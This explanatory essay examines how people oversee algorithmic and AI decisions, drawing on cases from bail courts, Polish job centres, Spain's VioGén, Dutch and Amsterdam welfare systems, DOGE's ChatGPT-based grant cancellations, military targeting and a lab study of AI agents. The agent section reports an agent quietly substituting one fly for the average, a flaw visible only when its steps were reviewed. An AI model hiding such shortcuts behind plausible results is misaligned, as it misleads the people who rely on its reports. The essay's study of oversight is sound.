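In the United States, a bail judge decides whether a defendant may go free before trial. In some courts, an algorithm estimates the risk that the defendant will misbehave if released and recommends a decision, which the judge can override. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied whether these overrides improve decisions. Their data come from one US city and begin in October 2016, according to NBER's *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*.

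Overrides are hard to evaluate because nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. Angelova and her colleagues developed statistical methods to deal with this and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most made overrides no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. There was some evidence that these judges made more use of relevant information that the algorithm lacked, and overreacted less to striking events.

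A court could try to identify such judges and give only them the power to override. It would need to see many overrides by each judge, since a judge with five good overrides may just have been lucky. The court might do better to find out what information the best judges use and share that information with everyone, including whoever maintains the algorithm.

The results concern how well judges predict misconduct, not how much risk justifies jailing someone whom no court has convicted, which is a value choice. Suppose one judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 105 of those released (15%) misbehave, while another releases 800 of a similar group and 136 (17%) misbehave. The second judge's record looks worse, but 100 more people await trial at home. If an algorithm could also release 800 people with only 112 cases of misconduct, it would be better than the second judge at choosing whom to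 release, however highly that judge valued liberty. The comparison would still not show whether 700 or 800 was the right number to release.

This suggests that lawmakers or the courts should decide how much risk to accept, an algorithm should estimate each defendant's risk, and judges with relevant extra information should be able to correct the estimate. A judge who overrides the algorithm because she thinks the accepted level of risk is too high disagrees with the policy, so her court should count such overrides separately from corrections to the estimate.

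Voters can hold elected judges responsible for how much risk they accept, but elections do not necessarily make judges' decisions more accurate. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, yet the amount of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, so if voters wanted stricter decisions, they got them only briefly. A published limit on acceptable risk would apply equally to people arrested before and after an election.

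## What happens to human judgement inside institutions

A bail judge who disagrees with an algorithm can overrule it without asking a manager. Most officials who work with AI, by contrast, have supervisors, deadlines and targets, which experiments seldom reproduce. Audits, court files and journalists' investigations record how these officials behave. Because these sources mostly cover systems that went wrong or were challenged in court, they are a poor guide to how often oversight fails, but a better guide to why it fails.

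### Scores that officials rarely change

From 2014, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help each person could receive. A clerk asked questions and entered the answers, and the computer assigned a profile that the clerk could change. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, published labour ministry figures showing that clerks changed the profile in 0.58% of cases. Maciej Kuziemski and Gianluca Misuraca, who compared several governments' use of AI in 2020, write that clerks rarely made changes because they had little time, feared repercussions from their supervisors and believed that the process was objective.

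Spanish police officers who receive a report of domestic violence answer about 35 questions in VioGén, which then rates the risk of further violence. They may raise the rating but not lower it. Auditors found that officers accept 95% of ratings, which implies that they raise about 5%. The rule reflects a value judgement that leaving a woman in danger is worse than protecting one who was safe.

Every corrected error is an override, so the override rate limits the share of errors that reviewers can have corrected. If they override a share d of all outputs and the system is wrong in a share e, they have corrected at most d/e of its errors. If both systems were wrong in 10% of cases, the Polish clerks could have corrected at most 5.8% of the errors and the Spanish officers at most half.

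Nobody knows VioGén's true error rates. In 2024 the New York Times reported that Lobna Hemid's husband killed her seven weeks after VioGén rated her risk as low and the police accepted the rating. It also reported on an official review of 98 killings, in which VioGén had rated 55 of the victims at low or negligible risk. The review doesn't show how often the software is wrong, because it covered only women who had died.

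In Poland the larger choice was how much help to give people in each profile. People in the third profile, whom the software judged furthest from finding work, qualified for very little. A clerk could move someone out of that profile but could not decide that people in it deserved more help. The Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the system in 2018 because the law had not specified what data the system could use, and the government abolished it the following year.

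### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. An algorithm played a leading role, according to Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI*, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

According to Amnesty International's 2021 report *Xenophobic Machines*, the algorithm scored applications for risk, and not having Dutch nationality raised the score. The applications with the highest scores went to an official for review, but she was not told why they had scored so high. She could look for mistakes in a file, but she could not tell whether the algorithm had selected it for a good reason.

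People were responsible for much of the harm that followed. As the authority applied the rules, a parent who had made a small mistake, such as failing to prove one payment, could have to repay a whole year's allowance. Officials also investigated some parents as a group because they used the same childminding agency. Even a perfectly accurate algorithm would have led officials to parents with small mistakes, and the repayment rule would still have ruined them.

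At least one official objected. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, wrote in an internal memo that the authority had treated a group of parents wrongly and should compensate them. Her managers set the advice aside. She understood the problem years before parliament did but had no power to stop the recoveries.

### Amsterdam tests a system and drops it

Two and a half years after the government fell, Amsterdam tried out its own algorithm, Smart Check, which used 15 pieces of information to score each new welfare application. Any application that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit her home. Previously, staff had chosen which applications to investigate. The city wanted to investigate fewer applications, reject a higher share of those it investigated, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups.

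In its entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the city promised that an employee would check the results. It also promised to decide after the pilot whether this way of working was better for its citizens, which turned out to matter more.

Amsterdam gave journalists the code for its welfare fraud algorithm and ran tests for them on the city's data. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares the original model's treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants.

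| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share of those flags that were wrong | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model was harder on Dutch applicants by the second measure and on everyone else by the other three. The city chose to equalise the third measure, reasoning that needless investigations harm people, so each group should bear an equal share of that burden.

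The third figure in each column is the product of the first two, which is why the measures conflict. Suppose the city had lowered the third figure for non-Dutch applicants to 13.70% by flagging fewer of them, with a third of those flags still wrong. It would have flagged 41.1% of non-Dutch applicants, still more than the share of Dutch applicants it flagged, and a flag on a Dutch applicant would still have been more likely to be wrong. Choosing a measure of fairness is therefore a value choice much like setting w, except that in Amsterdam the people responsible knew they were making it and wrote down their reasons.

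The city first ran the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one to be wrongly flagged. The developers then retrained the model, giving some past cases more weight and others less, and most of this gap disappeared. However, the original model had also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and that gap grew after the retraining.

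From June to August 2023 the city used the corrected model on all incoming applications. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Investigations increased but were hardly any better at finding problems than before. In late November the city shelved the system.

An investigator who visited a wrongly flagged woman could have cleared her, but would not have learned that the model was flagging too many women. Learning that required counting the errors in each group, which other governments had not done. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias.

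Amsterdam may have shelved its model too early. Lighthouse Reports thinks a higher cut-off could easily have reduced the number of investigations, although the reversal of the bias is harder to explain. The staff had also been biased, wrongly investigating women more often than men, and shelving the model did not correct that.

MIT Technology Review reported that the city followed emerging best practices and spent a vast amount of time and money on the project. It also reported that the city's Participation Council, which speaks for welfare recipients, had opposed the project. Equal error rates would not have satisfied anyone who thought the city should not score applicants at all.

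### A chatbot and 1,400 grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) had awarded to scholars, museums and other organisations. Scholarly associations and writers sued and obtained thousands of internal documents. The judge found that two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, had made the decisions (McMahon, 2026, *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*). Neither had any experience of government or of judging work in the humanities.

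President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff had already rated the grants for their connection to DEI and marked many "N/A". The plaintiffs count 1,162 of these in their court filing, American Council of Learned Societies' *Plaintiffs' Statement of Undisputed Material Facts* (2026). Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each of these grants and asked it to say, in under 120 characters, whether the grant related "at all" to DEI. He did not define DEI, and neither he nor Cavanaugh read the grant applications.

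The words "at all" in effect set a very low cut-off. ChatGPT answered yes for an edition of ancient Roman laws and for recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra. It also answered yes for a series of discussions about Chinese American veterans, but no for a reading programme for veterans in West Texas. Fox combined ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in a list that marked 1,057 grants as DEI.

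Normally a grant application passes through expert panels, staff and an advisory council before the chair decides. This time, the acting chair, Michael McDonald, received Fox's list without learning that ChatGPT had written many of its reasons. He saw that some made no sense. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated reasons showed no link to DEI, but added, "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE sent the cancellation notices from outside the agency's email system and typed McDonald's name at the bottom.

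All this took about three weeks from the first meeting. Fox told McDonald that he was "getting pressure from the top", which Cavanaugh later admitted was a tactic to speed things up. According to the American Council of Learned Societies filing, McDonald could not recommend saving any DEI-related grant. He could recommend saving others only if they concerned the American Revolution or if cancelling them would reflect badly on the administration.

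About 40 grants survived, many of them for archives such as George Washington's papers. According to the filing, DOGE also cancelled most of the roughly 400 grants that neither the staff nor ChatGPT had linked to DEI. Even if all the survivors came from this group, only about one in ten of its grants survived. McDonald testified that the aim was to start with "a clean slate" as far as possible. ChatGPT therefore seems to have been used more to supply reasons for cancelling grants than to set priorities.

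In May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations were unlawful because they punished people for their viewpoints, classified grants by race, sex and religion, and were made by DOGE without legal authority. She also rejected any attempt to blame ChatGPT, holding that an AI system's classifications become the government's own when the government adopts them. The government appealed in July, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

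McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But Congress had already settled part of this trade-off by instructing the NEH to pay particular regard to traditionally underrepresented scholars and institutions. DOGE treated a similar concern as a reason to cancel grants. More accurate answers from ChatGPT would not have given DOGE the authority to do that.

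The government's first official record of the decision contained 27 documents, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. The government produced about 3,700 more after the court ordered it to search properly. Most people who lose a grant or a benefit cannot afford that kind of lawsuit, so similar uses of chatbots could easily go unnoticed.

### Seconds to review a target

While states negotiate over autonomous weapons, armies already use AI to help choose targets for people to approve. In October 2026, Robin Geiss, director of the UN's disarmament research institute, warned that AI was "on track to crowding out human decision-making" in war. He said that AI shortens the time between finding a target and striking it, and lets forces attack far more targets each day (Global Issues, *AI on track to ‘crowd out’ human decision-making in warfare*, 2026).

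Geiss's warning included no figures for how long people spend on each target, and armies rarely publish them. The most detailed public account is an April 2024 investigation by the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on six unnamed intelligence officers. They described Lavender, a system that marked men in Gaza as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was male, and added nothing beyond a stamp of approval. The officers also said the army knew Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

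If that account is accurate, the check could catch the system mistaking a woman for a militant, but not mistaking one man for another. The officers also said that commanders had decided how many civilians a strike on a junior militant was allowed to kill, at times as many as 15 or 20, so the officer with 20 seconds did not make that value judgement.

The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its analysts must verify every target independently. Outsiders cannot settle the dispute without the military's records.

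In 2024 Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps wanted to be able to make 1,000 decisions about targets in an hour, and that about 20 people using its AI-assisted system could do work that had once taken about 2,000. If 20 people shared 1,000 decisions equally over an hour, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time. That might be enough to confirm that a vehicle is a tank, but hardly enough to consider whether destroying it is worth the risk to people living nearby.

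### Overseeing AI agents in a laboratory

An agent may take hundreds of steps before anyone sees a result, so its user has to judge both the result and how the agent reached it. Passi and Singh (2026) observed a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. Their study for the research institute Data & Society, *The Oversight Fallacy*, describes three ways to oversee an agent: auditing its work afterwards, monitoring it live and steering it beforehand.

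In one task, an agent had to work out whether fruit flies moved faster when a light was on. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged those averages, but it used one fly to represent them all. That fly happened to be typical, so the answer fell within the accepted range, and the researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. A city's agent could make the same mistake by using a single street to judge how much a whole district needs its road, and its estimate might be right this year but badly wrong the next.

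Auditing takes time, and any harm may already have happened. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five agents worked together on a question about the birthplaces of US presidents, which a person could answer with an atlas and a list of presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages containing 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

Live monitoring could catch a mistake before it spreads, but only if the user knows what to look for. Ryo, a researcher in the study, plotted the positions of a walking fly's left and right legs, which should alternate. If they did not, something had already gone wrong. But the plot would still look plausible if an agent attached every label to the wrong video frame. This could happen when the agent moved data between the programming languages Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one.

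The team did not watch its agents continuously, so the fieldwork is better evidence of what a person monitoring an agent would need than of how well monitoring works.

Steering means setting an agent's instructions, limits and permissions before it starts. The researchers disagreed about how much to specify. An agent given a short prompt had to choose more of the method itself, and did slightly worse in a small experiment. A detailed prompt cost more to run, and one researcher worried that it would "smuggle a solution" into what was supposed to be a test.

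A council has less reason to worry about that, because it wants its own priorities in the instructions. If it asks an agent to draft a maintenance programme without specifying w, the agent has to weigh traffic against access somehow, and the choice may be buried in step 40 of a long log. But the council can steer only the choices it foresees, and an agent may have to decide halfway through whether to count a school bus as one vehicle or 50 passengers.

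Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify who can halt an agent, withdraw its access or order a rerun, and that they count this work as part of someone's job. Otherwise the user risks becoming a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. The proposals are sensible, but the study did not test them. Its detailed cases come from one laboratory, where experts knew what a good method looked like. Few council officials could say as precisely what makes a good method for ranking roads.

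### Unfilled posts at the UN

An organisation can keep a person in the loop and still reduce the number of people who do the job. In the opinion article *Artificial Intelligence at UN*, Abdellaoui (2026) argues that this is happening in the UN's language services. She writes that the UN leaves posts empty when translators retire, and that the remaining staff take on more work on the assumption that technology will fill the gap. She also says productivity standards have risen, partly because managers expect gains from AI.

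The UN says AI is meant to make its staff more efficient, not to eliminate jobs. Its spokesperson, Stéphane Dujarric, told reporters on 24 November 2026 that the organisation uses AI in translation and analysis "always with a human in the loop". When they pressed him, he acknowledged a staff cut of about 20% the previous year and said that technology had led the UN to eliminate posts.

Both accounts could be true. The UN is also short of money, so it might have left some posts empty even if it had not adopted AI. If a translation section lost a fifth of its staff and still had to produce as many pages, each remaining translator would have to handle a quarter more. AI might save more than enough time on routine documents to cover the extra pages. It would probably save less on a resolution that diplomats had deliberately left ambiguous, because the translator has to preserve the ambiguity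 in another language. Abdellaoui's article is an argument about working conditions and does not show that translations have become worse.

### What separated the cases

| Case | Who made the decision | What they could see | Departures from the system | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish job centres | Clerks | The person and their answers | 0.58% | A constitutional ruling, then the government |
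| VioGén, Spain | Police officers | The victim's account and the rating | About 5%, all upwards | Nothing; it is still in use |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Tax officials | The file, with no reason for the score | No figure | The press and parliament |
| Smart Check, Amsterdam | Investigators for each case; the city for the system | Error rates for each group, at city level | The city dropped the system | The city itself |
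| US humanities grants | Two DOGE employees | Short descriptions | About 40 grants spared | A federal court, subject to appeal |

Low override rates alone do not distinguish AI advice from human advice. Chairs of the NEH had accepted their advisory council's recommendations more than 90% of the time, and a former acting chair testified that they did so because they trusted the expert reviewers. The clerks in Poland may have trusted the computer in the same way. But the reviewers had read the grant applications and argued about them, so the chairs had good reason to trust them.

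Heavy workloads help explain the cases in Poland and, if the officers' account is accurate, in Gaza. They do not explain what happened to the humanities grants. Despite the rush, McDonald noticed that the reasons were poor, and an extra month would not have helped him if the decision still belonged to DOGE. Palmen likewise had enough time to write a careful memo. Giving reviewers more time helps only if someone has to act on what they find.

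People can have formal authority over a decision but be afraid to use it. Polish clerks had a legal right to change a profile but feared their supervisors, and McDonald headed his agency but received an email suggesting that he might no longer be on DOGE's "side". This fear is hard to measure because people who are too afraid to object leave no record of their disagreement. An organisation could at least check whether staff who often override a system receive worse appraisals than those who rarely do.

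The cases also differed in who could stop the system. Amsterdam's officials had decided beforehand what would count as success, and they could end the pilot themselves when it failed. In Poland, the Netherlands and the United States, courts, journalists or politicians had to intervene, in some cases after years of harm. Passing a test before launch would not have been enough to protect applicants in Amsterdam, because the corrected model had looked fair until the city used it on new applications.

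Stopping was also relatively easy for Amsterdam. The pilot lasted three months, the city had made no promise to abandon fraud checks, and it still had staff who knew how to screen applications. If it had laid them off in June to pay for the software, nobody could have taken over from the model in November.
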